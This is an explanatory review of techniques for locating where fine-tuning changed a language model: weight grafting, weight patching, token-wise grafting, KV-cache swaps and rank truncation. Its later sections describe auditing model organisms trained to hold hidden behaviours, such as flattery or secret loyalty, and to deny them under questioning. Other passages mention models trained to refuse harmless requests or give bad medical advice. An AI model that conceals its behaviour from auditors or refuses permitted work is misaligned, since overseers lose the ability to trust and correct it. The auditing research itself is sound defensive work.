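Panigrahi and colleagues used an optimizer in 2023. Their mask γ is a list of doses, one for every weight, and each dose is either 0 or 1. The aim is a mask with very few 1s whose hybrid performs almost as well as the fine-tuned model. Gradient descent cannot adjust an entry that is only ever 0 or 1, so during the search each entry can take values in between:

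γ = γ₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ₀) ⊙ σ(S)

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and γ₀ is a starting mask that selects the weights that changed most in fine-tuning. S is a list of adjustable numbers, and σ maps each of them to a value between 0 and 1. At the start σ(S) is close to 0, so γ is almost equal to γ₀. Raising an entry of S removes a weight that was in the starting mask or adds one that was not. The optimizer adjusts S for 100 steps to reduce the hybrid's error on the task, while the weights stay fixed.

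The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on 13 text classification tasks. The masks selected at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafts kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. For four of the tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted equally small sets chosen in other ways:

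| Task | Fine-tuned model | Learned mask | Fisher mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| News topic (AG News) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

The scores are percentages (accuracy for the first three tasks and F1, a related measure, for the last). The Fisher mask selects the weights to which the original model's predictions are most sensitive. The random mask is a matched control, and comparing against it gives a less flattering result than "95% of the accuracy" does. On QNLI, the learned mask kept 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy but 91% of the gain over the random mask. The result is still striking, because a random graft 100 times larger also scored 50.7%.

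The weights in the learned masks were mostly in the middle layers. They belonged mainly to the attention value matrices (which determine what information a head carries from other positions), the first MLP matrix and the normalization weights. Selecting the most-changed weights without the search worked much worse at this size.

An optimized mask is weaker evidence about the original training run than these scores suggest. Choosing 8,500 weights out of about 85 million to reduce the error on a task is a form of training, and the search could assemble a good classifier from changes that the fine-tuned model hardly relies on. The graft and the fine-tuned model gave the same answer on 95.3% of the sentiment examples, compared with the roughly 86% expected from their accuracies if their errors were unrelated. But any two classifiers tend to fail on the same hard examples, so the higher agreement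 doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model relies on the changes in the graft. A better control would run the same search on the weight difference from an unrelated fine-tuning run. If that also produced a good classifier, the skill would be coming from the search rather than the original training.

A mask can also reproduce one behavior and leave out another. On the six tasks that compare two sentences, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.2 percentage points in the fine-tuned models but only 3.6 in the grafts. The grafts reproduced most of the accuracy without most of the overconfidence, so an auditor investigating overconfidence would need a mask optimized to reproduce it.

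The result also depends on how the model was trained. Models fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW contained no small grafts that performed well. Adding a penalty on weight changes during fine-tuning produced models that did, but an auditor who receives a finished checkpoint can't add one. GPT-2 small needed masks five times as large. All the tasks had a short list of possible answers, so the results don't show that a tiny mask exists for a behavior such as giving bad medical advice in free text.

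Later work has changed both the selection rule and the intervention. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) selects weight changes using the curvature of the loss, which works much better than selecting by size. In its masks, changes from instruction-following and code training dominated the MLP matrices. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) also selects the token positions where the fine-tuned weights apply.

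### Swapping one head or one neuron

Weight patching, a method from Sun and colleagues, scores each attention head or neuron separately. It copies the component's fine-tuned weights into the base model and measures how far that moves the base model toward the fine-tuned one.

For a neuron, the graft covers everything the neuron uses. In Llama models the MLP computes

MLP(x) = (SiLU(x · W_gate) ⊙ (x · W_up)) · W_down

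where SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. Neuron j uses column j of W_gate and column j of W_up to compute its number, and row j of W_down is the vector that it adds to the residual stream. Weight patching replaces all three. In Llama 3.2 3B that is 9,216 weights.

For an attention head, the graft replaces the query and output weights but not the key and value weights, because many recent models share keys and values among several heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 heads share eight sets, so replacing one set would alter four heads at once. Leaving these weights out keeps the test specific to one head, but a low score then doesn't fully rule out the head's involvement. Fine-tuning may have changed the value weights that the head uses, and the masks of Panigrahi and colleagues were concentrated partly in value weights.

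### An internal direction as the measure

One neuron rarely changes a written answer, so scoring neurons by their effect on the text would give almost all of them zero. Sun and colleagues instead measure a direction in the residual stream, which they call an anchor. To find it, they run the fine-tuned model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain an instruction, such as a request to write in capital letters. They subtract the residual stream without the instruction from the stream with it at a fixed token position, then average the differences over all pairs.

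This gives one direction per layer. They then add each direction to the base model's stream and keep the layer where doing so is most effective at making the model follow the instruction. The chosen layers are a little past the middle: layer 17 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, 20 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 27 of 40 in Llama 2 13B. With the direction added, the base models follow the instructions about as well as the instruction-tuned ones.

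Let F(M, x) be the similarity between this direction and model M's residual stream at the anchor when M processes prompt x. The score of component c is the share of the gap between the two checkpoints that its graft closes, averaged over prompts:

E_w(c) = average of [F(M_hybrid, x) − F(M_base, x)] / [F(M_ft, x) − F(M_base, x)]

If the similarity is 0.20 in the base model, 0.60 in the fine-tuned model and 0.22 in the hybrid, the component closes 0.02 of the 0.40 gap, so its score is 5%. Dividing by the gap makes scores comparable between prompts, but it also makes them unstable on any prompt where the two checkpoints barely differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

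### Estimating every swap from one gradient

Testing every neuron this way takes a very long time, so Sun and colleagues derive an approximation. A graft changes each weight p in component c by Δ_p. For small changes, the effect on F is close to the sum of the separate effects of these weights, each equal to the size of the change times the slope of F with respect to that weight:

F(θ_base + Δ_c) − F(θ_base) ≈ Σ_p Δ_p · ∂F/∂θ_p

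This is the first term of a Taylor expansion around the base weights. Dividing by the gap between the checkpoints and averaging over prompts gives an estimate of E_w. This saves compute because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass. One pass per prompt is therefore enough to score every head and neuron in the network.

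Suppose a neuron contributes u · d to F, where u is an input weight and d an output weight. If fine-tuning moves u from 1 to 1.2 and d from 1 to 1.1, the contribution rises from 1 to 1.32. The estimated change is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30, which is close to the true change of 0.32 and omits only the product of the two weight changes, 0.02. But if both weights start at 0 and end at 1, both slopes are zero at the start, so the estimate is 0 even though the true change is 1. The approximation can therefore miss a neuron that was nearly inactive before fine-tuning, where a new behavior could plausibly appear.

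Sun and colleagues compared the estimated rankings with exact ones on three consumer graphics cards:

| Model | Shared top 20 heads | Shared top 1,000 neurons | Time for all neurons, exact | Time for all neurons, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

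There is little reason to rely on the estimate for attention heads, since the exact test took less than an hour even in the largest model. For neurons, the estimate makes searching the whole network practical, but in the 13B model about half of the 1,000 neurons it ranked highest were not in the exact test's top 1,000. Three model sizes from different Llama generations are too few to show that size caused the decline.

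An auditor could use the estimate to pick a generous shortlist of neurons, then run the exact test on those. The exact test took roughly three seconds per neuron on the 13B model, which has about 553,000 neurons, so checking 5,000 of them would take between four and five hours. Sun and colleagues ran exact neuron tests in only a limited set of cases, mainly to assess the approximation, so most of their findings about neurons rely on the estimated ranking.

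### Shallow neurons and middle-layer heads

The main experiments compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of the three Llama models on six kinds of instruction from IFEval. These tell the model to avoid commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, put it in quotation marks, highlight a number of sections, or write entirely in capital letters.

Sun and colleagues also ran activation patching with the same prompts and anchor, copying each component's output, rather than its weights, from the fine-tuned model into the base model. The two methods' rankings had little in common. On the capital-letter task, activation patching scored heads in the middle layers and neurons near them highest, while weight patching scored neurons in the early layers highest. All three model sizes showed this pattern.

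Their explanation is that the early neurons hold the change and the middle heads collect and pass on its effects, as the 17 heads may do in the medical case.

To test it, Sun and colleagues disabled the top-ranked components in the instruction-tuned model and grafted the same components into the base model. They did this separately for components before and after the anchor layer, because nothing after that layer can affect the stream at the anchor. For the later components they measured how closely the hybrid's next-token probabilities matched the instruction-tuned model's. The results on the capital-letter task were:

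| Components | When disabled | When grafted |
|---|---|---|
| Early heads ranked highest by activation patching | performance falls sharply | little recovery |
| Early neurons ranked highest by weight patching | performance falls even more | much stronger recovery |
| Later heads | some matter | little recovery |
| Later neurons | performance collapses quickly | large recovery |

"Early" here means before the anchor. In sample answers from the 3B model, the base model wrote in capital letters after receiving the neurons chosen by weight patching, but not after receiving the components chosen by activation patching. The contrast between heads and neurons also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 3B.

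Part of this contrast arises because the experiments grafted equal percentages of heads and neurons, from 1% to 5%, rather than equal numbers of weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, 5% of the neurons contain about 106 million replaceable weights, whereas 5% of the heads contain about 26 million, so the neuron grafts replaced about four times as many weights. A fair comparison would match the number of weights.

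The comparison between the two ranking methods also favors weight patching. Grafting the top 5% of heads and neurons from either list into the base models recovered much of the instruction following, and the lists from weight patching did consistently better. But weight patching selects components whose weights have an effect when grafted, so it should do well on a test that grafts weights. The result confirms that the effects of grafting components individually can predict the effect of grafting them together. It doesn't show that activation patching fails to find where a signal has its effect while the model runs, which is what that method is for.

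Ranking neurons by their gate weights alone, or by their up weights alone, gave much the same list as ranking by the complete neuron, but ranking by the down weights alone gave a much poorer match. Grafting the gate and up weights together also recovered more than grafting either alone. Instruction tuning seems to have changed mainly when these neurons activate, and to a lesser extent what they add to the residual stream. The top neurons also differed between tasks. When Sun and colleagues grafted 2,000 early neurons selected for one kind of instruction, recovery was usually strongest on that kind. An auditor who locates one changed behavior therefore shouldn't assume that related behaviors depend on the same neurons.

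### Tracing back from the heads

If early neurons provide input to the middle heads, working backward from the heads should lead to those neurons. Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation patching. For each head, they computed which change to its input would most increase the anchor score, then ranked earlier neurons by how much their weight changes pushed the input in that direction. They compared the top 200 neurons for each head with the neurons they had found directly by weight patching.

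On average over the 20 heads and six tasks, the overlap was 35% in the 3B model, 34% in the 8B model and 37% in the 13B model. For the best-matching head, it was 54% to 57%. The overlap varied widely between tasks, and in the 3B model the average over the 20 heads was 51% for capital letters and 25% for avoiding commas. Two random lists of 200 neurons would share almost none, so the heads and neurons are clearly related.

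However, some of the overlap is built into the calculation, because both rankings multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same anchor score. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to a neuron's weights is a sum over all paths from the neuron to the anchor, and the traced ranking uses the part that passes through one head's input. The two lists would therefore tend to share neurons even if the anchor were a poor measure of the behavior. An independent test would graft the traced neurons and check whether the output of those heads changes as predicted.

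### How far the "source" claim holds

The claim that the early neurons are the source of the behavior depends first on the anchor, which comes from the fine-tuned model's activations. A high score means that a graft makes the base model's internal state resemble the fine-tuned model's in one direction, but the hybrid's output might not change. Sun and colleagues partly address this concern by reading the text generated with the joint grafts. For one task in the 8B model, they also replaced the anchor score with the difference from the instruction-tuned model's next-token probabilities, and most of the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons stayed the same.

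Bias from the choice of tasks is harder to rule out. The six tasks were selected because their anchors were strong enough for reliable analysis, while the other IFEval tasks gave directions that were too weak. This selection favors behaviors that depend on a single, stable internal direction. A behavior spread over several directions, or one that appears only in rare situations, might have no usable anchor and a different arrangement of components. The auditor could then apply the same gradient formula to a logit margin, because the derivation doesn't require an anchor.

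Single grafts also miss interactions, and here they probably miss more of them for deeper neurons. An early neuron receives nearly the same input in both checkpoints because few changed layers come before it, so its fine-tuned weights can work almost normally in the base model. A deeper neuron may have learned to respond to a signal that only the fine-tuned early layers produce. Grafted alone, it never receives that signal and gets a low score, even if the behavior depends on it. Zhou's results show that this bias can be large: late layers had about three times as much effect after instruction-tuned early layers as after base ones. One would therefore expect such a test to favor shallow neurons, whether or not training concentrated the behavior there.

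There is direct evidence that these neurons do not act independently. Disabling a fairly small set of the early ones made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behavior. The effects of the later neurons were closer to additive. To check for the bias toward early layers, an auditor could restore base weights to one neuron at a time in the fine-tuned model. The gradient shortcut also works in this direction if the auditor takes the slopes at the fine-tuned weights and reverses the sign of Δ. Deep neurons that score low when grafted but high when restored would be those that depend on changes in earlier layers.

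Sun and colleagues use "source" only relative to the two checkpoints and to heads and neurons as the units. They offer model merging as further support. When they merged specialist models and gave each one more weight in the components where it scored highest, the result had the best average performance in three of four combinations. However, the merger of a coding model and an instruction model reached 54.0% accuracy on IFEval, compared with 35.5% for the instruction model alone. Preserving a localized skill can't by itself explain that improvement.

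### Whole MLP blocks and activation patching

Activation patching sometimes ranks MLP blocks above attention heads. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) used it to compare Pythia-410M with copies fine-tuned on GSM8K, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and on PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). The paper ranked the model's 384 heads and 24 MLP blocks (each the whole MLP of one layer) by the effect of copying in their outputs from the fine-tuned model, one component at a time. In every case, three to five of the top five components were MLP blocks. The choice of unit matters because a single neuron has much less influence than a whole block and is less likely to outrank a head.

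Copying the top five components into the base model recovered 93% of the improvement on MMLU and 103% on PubMedQA, but only 34% on GSM8K. Copying 16 components recovered 69% on GSM8K. Improvement was measured by the average log-probability per token that the model gave to the correct answer and its end marker.

The end marker explains much of the difference. It accounted for 89% of the improvement on MMLU and at least 60% on PubMedQA, but only 6% on GSM8K, where answers are long worked solutions. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU was 23.9%, no better than guessing among four options. The five components seem mainly to make the model stop after a short answer, so the result is weak evidence about where medical or general knowledge is located. An auditor who measures change by log-probability should check which tokens produce it before labeling the components.

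Asiaee also explains why the scores of separate components can add up to more than 100%. Suppose component u feeds component v and affects the output only through v. If training changes only u's weights, copying the fine-tuned output of either component reproduces the whole change, so each scores 100% and the sum is 200%. Grafting weights avoids this error because v's weights did not change, but it can still count redundant components twice.

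Small models allow a cleaner test when the heads that were changed are known. Asiaee fine-tuned only three of the 16 heads in a small transformer, then added three decoys whose internal values changed strongly but had little effect on the output. Using activation patching to select heads one at a time gave an average overlap of 0.80 with the true set (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 0.48 for selecting the heads whose values had changed most. In a larger Pythia model trained on PubMedQA, copying the five components with the largest changes into the base model made it worse at the task.

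### Why a located change may be a poor place to edit

A developer who has found the responsible components may want to retrain only those. Asiaee tested this by training LoRA adapters on selected layers, keeping the number of trainable weights equal. On GSM8K, training the layers chosen by activation patching gave an average loss of 1.310, worse than training randomly chosen layers (1.278) or spreading the trainable weights over all layers (1.227). On the other two tasks, the chosen layers did slightly better than random ones, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The test was not ideal because it chose layers by their attention heads, although the MLP blocks had ranked higher.

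Earlier work on factual knowledge supports the same conclusion. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared how much each layer mattered when researchers traced a fact through the model's activations with how well they could rewrite the fact by changing that layer's weights. Once the analysis accounted for which layer the edit changed, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

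These experiments concern where new training works well, which is a separate question from where an earlier run stored its changes. An auditor with both checkpoints can repair the model more directly by restoring the suspected weights than by retraining them, but still needs to test the repair on the model's written answers.

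## Swapping weights at chosen token positions

Every hybrid so far uses the same mixture of weights for the whole text, but a changed component may matter only at certain words. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model which actors starred together in new films. The model could retrieve the co-star while it processes the first actor's name, or only when it produces the second name. Grafting weights across the whole sentence gives the same result in both cases.

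Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, distinguish the two cases by changing the mixture from one token to the next. They call the method dynamic weight grafting, and they presented the work at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. In the notation of the hybrid formula, component c has these weights at token position t:

θ_c(t) = θ_base,c + γ_c(t) · Δ_c

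γ_c(t) is either 0 or 1. A component can be one matrix, such as the attention output matrix of layer 12, or a whole layer. If γ_c has the same value at every position, the formula describes an ordinary graft, like those that Panigrahi and colleagues built with their masks.

### One sentence, token by token

One of the training texts pairs Tom Cruise with Josh Hartnett in a fictional film. The test prompt is "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with", and the correct next token is "Josh".

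At each token, every attention layer computes a key and a value from the residual stream and stores both in the KV cache. At later tokens, the layer compares a new query with the stored keys and uses the results to weight and combine the stored values. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through this cache.

Suppose the auditor wants the fine-tuned weights to act only at the actor's name and at the last word:

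1. Load the fine-tuned weights and process "Tom Cruise". Every layer stores the keys and values that these weights produce.
2. Switch to the base weights and process "starred in a movie". The base queries can draw on the fine-tuned keys and values for the name, and the base weights add their own entries for these four words.
3. Switch back to the fine-tuned weights and process "with". The fine-tuned queries now work on a mixed store, with fine-tuned entries for the name and base entries for the words after it.
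4. Convert the final stream into logits and record the rank of "Josh". The main experiments use the base model's output matrix for this step.

Switching back to base weights in step 2 doesn't erase the stored entries for the name, so a graft at the name can still affect the prediction five words later.

### What activation patching overwrites

Nief and colleagues argue that activation patching is poorly suited to this problem because the residual stream is a running sum. At layer 20, the stream at the last token contains everything the earlier layers added, including what attention moved there from the name. Replacing the stream there deletes all of it. If accuracy falls, the auditor can't tell whether layer 20 retrieves the fact or passes on what an earlier layer retrieved. Replacing the stream at an early layer can also remove information that later attention needs to select the right position.

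The difference is easiest to see for one component. Let z be the stream that enters it and f(z) what it adds:

| Operation in the base model | Stream after the component |
|---|---|
| None | z_base + f_base(z_base) |
| Copy the fine-tuned stream | z_ft + f_ft(z_ft) |
| Copy the component's fine-tuned output | z_base + f_ft(z_ft) |
| Graft the component's weights | z_base + f_ft(z_base) |

Only the graft applies the changed weights to the base model's own input.

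The argument is strongest against copying the whole stream at one position. It is weaker against copying one component's output, which leaves z_base in place, although f_ft(z_ft) still includes the effects of earlier changes. Copying the stream at every position of a layer boundary is equivalent to a weight swap, so it deletes no more than the swap does.

The objection doesn't apply to one of the paper's main grafts, the one at "Tom Cruise". Those tokens open the prompt, so the fine-tuned weights there compute the same keys and values as in the complete fine-tuned model. Copying the stored keys and values would have the same effect as grafting the weights, apart from the effect of any start marker that the tokenizer adds. Swapping weights is therefore more useful for grafts at later tokens and grafts of single components.

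Grafting a single component at chosen token positions has the same weakness as other single-component grafts. z_base may lack the signal that a deeper component learned to respond to.

### Two routes to a new fact

The experiments used four small models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 1.1 2B. Nief and colleagues generated three datasets of 1,000 film records each. One paired fictional films with real actors, another paired fictional films with fictional actors, and the third shuffled the casts of real films. They used ten templates to turn each dataset into just under 10,000 training examples. Five templates were in the style of articles, and the other five were short texts or questions and answers.

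A hybrid passed if the correct token was among its five most likely next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose this lenient measure because the prompt also allows other continuations, such as "the" or a film title, and because a name can begin with several different tokens ("R", "Rob" or "Robert"). For fictional films with real actors, the results were:

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
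|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | close to the fine-tuned model in all four models |
| All positions except those | near zero in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, compared with 100% for fine-tuned Gemma |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| All positions except the last token | near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

Nief and colleagues call the effect at the name "enrichment" and the effect at the last token "recall". Grafting every position except these two is the same as restoring base weights at both in the fine-tuned model, so the first two rows show that the change there is needed, and the joint graft shows that it is also nearly enough. This evidence is unusually clear, since tests of whole layers often gave conflicting answers about whether a change was needed and whether it was enough.

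Either route alone is enough only for some models and facts. Recall alone retrieved about half of the facts in Gemma but did much worse in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Enrichment alone worked mainly in GPT-2 XL. In the other three models, accuracy was near zero when the last token had base weights, even if every other token had fine-tuned weights.

The words between the name and the last token also matter. In every model but Gemma, grafting all positions except the name worked better than grafting the last token alone, and the gap was large in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. But grafting only the words in between had almost no effect. Their effect depends on the change at the last token, so positions can interact just as layers can.

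In the first prompt, the last token is also the preposition that belongs to "starred", so the fact could be tied to that word rather than to the position. Nief and colleagues checked this with "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt? A: An actor named". The last token again mattered most, which suggests that recall depends on the token's position rather than on the preposition. The pattern was similar for the shuffled casts of real films, where the new facts contradicted what the models might already have learned.

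### Weak answers and real articles

Top-5 accuracy makes the single routes look stronger than they would in written answers. The paper shows five randomly sampled predictions from Gemma with only the last token grafted. The correct name was among the top five in four of them but came first in only one. In another, Gemma gave "John" a probability of 90.1% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%, which still counted as a success. With stricter cutoffs, the overall pattern remained but each route alone was weaker.

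Mixing weights can also make a model fall back on common words. With grafting only at the name's tokens, Gemma gave "a", "an" and "the" a combined probability of about 61% in one example, and the correct "Robert" 1.6%. Nief and colleagues suspect that the mixture of features leaves the model uncertain, so it favors tokens that are frequent in any context. A graft may therefore fail because the mixed weights disrupt the model's predictions, even if the position is important.

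The strength of each route also depends on the training. Nief and colleagues repeated the Gemma experiment with a tenth of the learning rate, no weight decay and 10,000 extra examples of web text and film reviews. Swapping at both positions still gave the best results, but swapping at either one alone recovered less than in the main experiments. Some of the redundancy in those experiments may therefore come from aggressive training on a narrow set of texts.

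The same weakening appeared when Gemma was fine-tuned on more natural data: 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rephrased versions of each. Grafting at the name and the last token nearly matched the fine-tuned model, and grafting everywhere else did no better than the base model. Each route alone recovered so little that the paper also reports top-50 accuracy. Gemma's original training data could have included information about some of the films despite their release dates, and 20 articles is a small sample.

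### Locating the recall step

Fine-tuning on film facts teaches a model both the facts and how to complete sentences that state such facts. To separate the two, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained only on "A starred with B" usually fails to complete "B starred with". They trained a task model on each pair of actors in one order and a fact model on both orders. On prompts in the order missing from the task model's training data, both models have learned what kind of answer is required, but only the fact model has learned the name.

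They then grafted components from the fact model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the attention output matrices and the MLPs worked nearly as well as grafting all the attention and MLP weights, and grafting them only in the last quarter of the network produced most of the effect. Grafting the MLPs without the output matrices reduced top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

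The fact model's query, key and value matrices added little because the task model had already learned which positions to draw on, so recall may still depend on these matrices. Nief and colleagues also built a hybrid of three models. They started with the original pretrained model and used the task model's attention at the name and the last token. At the last token, they also used the fact model's output matrices and MLPs in the second half of the network. This hybrid recovered a good part of the performance, which suggests that recall requires both attention suited to the task and late components that supply the particular name.

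Geva and colleagues had earlier found that disabling attention harmed fact retrieval more than disabling the MLPs did. The two results are compatible because disabling attention also removes the general ability to find the right position, which the graft into the task model leaves intact. The component results cover only Gemma and Llama well, since recall was weak in the other two models.

### From facts to refusals and bad advice

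A model can give a film fact in one token, but a refusal or a piece of bad advice spans a whole answer, so the auditor has to decide which weights process the system prompt, the user's request, the chat markers and each token of the answer. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) studies refusal by grafting attention matrices, MLPs and blocks of layers from safety-trained models into base models, but it applies those grafts at every token.

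*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) comes closer to a token-wise test. They used LoRA to fine-tune three chat models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 12 tasks. They then had the fine-tuned model process the prompt and the base model write the answer from the stored keys and values, and also tried the reverse. If the handover comes just before the last prompt token, this is exactly a weight swap by position. They also tested a later handover, in which both models process the last prompt token. The fine-tuned model supplies its stored keys and values, and the base model chooses the first word. In a third version, both models keep these roles for the whole answer.

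In one task, models were trained to refuse harmless requests. The base model refused when given the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values for the prompt, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped refusing when given the base model's. Answering in German followed the same pattern. For bad medical advice in Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful responses was 7.2% in the fine-tuned model and zero in the base model. It reached 4.8% when the base model chose every word but used the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values throughout. Skills such as extracting records in JSON format mostly did not transfer, so they seem to need the fine-tuned weights while the model writes.

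Much of the effect came from a few tokens. Loos and Eberle moved the handover between models through the text one token at a time and measured how closely the next-token probabilities matched each model's. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probabilities shifted sharply within the system prompt and at the chat markers before the answer. For harmful advice and flattery, the last prompt token had an especially large effect. These tokens were identical in every training example, which may have let training attach the behavior to them. The probabilities were measured on prepared answers, so they don't directly show how often a model misbehaves.

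Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, switched LoRA on for only part of the text in 18 models on six tasks. The models kept 83% of the improvement from fine-tuning when LoRA was active only on the input tokens, compared with 12% when it was active only on the answer tokens. A difference in setup may explain why skills failed to transfer in Loos and Eberle's study. Gröger and colleagues left LoRA on at the last input token, where the model predicts the first token of its answer, whereas Loos and Eberle always had the other model predict that first token. In a multiple-choice task, it may be the whole answer.

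The training method affects whether a fine-tuned model needs its own stored prompt to show the trained behavior. At the standard learning rate, German answers vanished when the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B used the base model's stored prompt. At ten times that rate, 64% of answers were still in German, and the separately trained refusal behavior persisted in every answer. The training method mattered much less when the base model used the fine-tuned model's stored prompt. Behavior mostly transferred about as strongly with full fine-tuning as with LoRA, although the stored prompt alone produced harmful advice in at most 1% of the base model's answers, compared with 5–8% for the fully fine-tuned models themselves. An auditor therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model needs its own stored prompt because a similar model did.

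Refusing harmless requests is also different from the safety behavior most auditors care about. Loos and Eberle cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models reused the keys and values that their base models had stored for the prompt. Most of the models became more harmful, and the values mattered more than the keys. So ordinary refusals appear to depend partly on how the safety-trained weights process the prompt.

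Such changes can go unnoticed when the model's answers stay correct. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) transferred stored keys and values between versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that the later version kept many correct answers because they scored far enough ahead of the alternatives.

Dynamic weight grafting could also identify which components matter at each position, but trying every combination is impossible. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers with seven large matrices each, so choosing base or fine-tuned weights for every matrix at each word of a seven-word prompt gives 2⁷⁸⁴ hybrids. Swapping the whole model at once in each of four parts of a chat (the system prompt, the request, the chat markers and the answer) gives only 16 combinations.

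Suppose fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. An auditor could restore the base weights at only the chat markers and compare the result with restoring them at an equal number of other tokens. If refusals return only in the first case, the next step would be to restore only the attention or MLP weights of a few layers at those markers. No one has yet tried this component-level test on refusals.

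## Keeping or removing directions within the weight difference

An auditor can divide the weight difference by direction as well as by layer, neuron or token position. Suppose training changed one matrix so that a model gives bad medical advice and also denies doing so. Each behavior may involve changes to nearly every number in the matrix, so the auditor couldn't separate them by selecting individual weights. But if the changes behind each behavior form different patterns across the matrix, the auditor may be able to keep one and remove the other.

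### Singular values and stable rank

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into patterns of this kind. For the weight difference of a single matrix, it gives

Δ = U Σ Vᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of U and V. They all have length 1, and those within each set are perpendicular to one another. The singular values σᵢ, on the diagonal of Σ, give the size of each component, from largest to smallest. For an input x, the weight difference adds this to the matrix's output:

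Δx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

So the first component adds the vector u₁ in proportion to how far the input lies along v₁. In terms of the hybrid formula, each component can have its own dose. Truncating to rank k sets the dose to 1 for the first k components and 0 for the rest. Truncating to rank 1 therefore grafts the largest component into the base matrix, or equivalently restores all the smaller ones in the fine-tuned matrix. Each matrix has its own decomposition, so rank-1 truncation keeps one direction per matrix. The bad-medical-advice model with LoRA additions on 336 matrices would keep 336 directions.

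The stable rank measures how concentrated a change is:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A 2 × 2 weight difference with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3 and 1, so its stable rank is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.11, although its ordinary rank is 2. If both singular values were 3, the stable rank would be 2. Truncating to rank 1 keeps a share of the squared size equal to 1 divided by the stable rank, which is 90% in the first case and 50% in the second.

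Discarding the smaller components can change the model's behavior even when the stable rank is low. In the first case, for the input (1, 1), the full change adds (3, 1) to the output and the truncated change adds (3, 0). For the input (0, 1), the full change adds (0, 1) and the truncated change adds nothing. A behavior that appears only on rare inputs, such as a backdoor, could depend entirely on a small component.

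### Rank truncation on models trained not to confess

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behavior from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and the other half from 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behavior when questioned. All of this training used LoRA.

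*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, introduces rank truncation as an auditing method. The researchers had noticed that most matrices in one adapter (the set of LoRA additions for a model) had stable ranks between 1 and 2. Their test had four steps:

1. Truncate every LoRA matrix product in the model to rank 1 and add the results to the base model.
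2. Ask the hybrid 15 general questions that invite it to describe any unusual traits.
3. Give the answers to an investigator model, GPT-5, which makes 10 guesses about the hidden behavior.
4. Count a success if another model judges that one of the guesses is correct.

They repeated the experiment nine times. Average success was 85–98% on document-trained models and 18–38% on transcript-trained models. One of the hidden behaviors was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When asked about its quirks, the full model said it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated model said it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, which was close to the actual behavior.

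*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also reports substantial improvements on document-trained models but results near the baseline on transcript-trained ones.

The improvement is smaller when compared with the best prompting tools. In the original benchmark, a tool that has the target model continue many varied pieces of raw text led to success on 82.6% and 86.6% of runs with the two groups of document-trained models. This tool doesn't need the base model. The comparison is uneven, because the investigator in that benchmark was Claude Haiku 4.5, and it could hold long conversations with the target. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5 the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 questions.

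Part of the gap between the two kinds of training probably comes from how often the models admitted their behavior before they were trained against confession. Document-trained models did so 59% of the time, and transcript-trained models only 10.5%. Even if truncation removed the concealment perfectly, a model that could not describe its behavior before that training would still be unlikely to do so. The method also did worse on behaviors that need a particular context than on overt ones such as deferring to users.

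### The unverified explanation for the result

The researchers suggest that the first singular component holds the hidden behavior and the later ones conceal it. They call this speculative, and the success rates don't test it directly.

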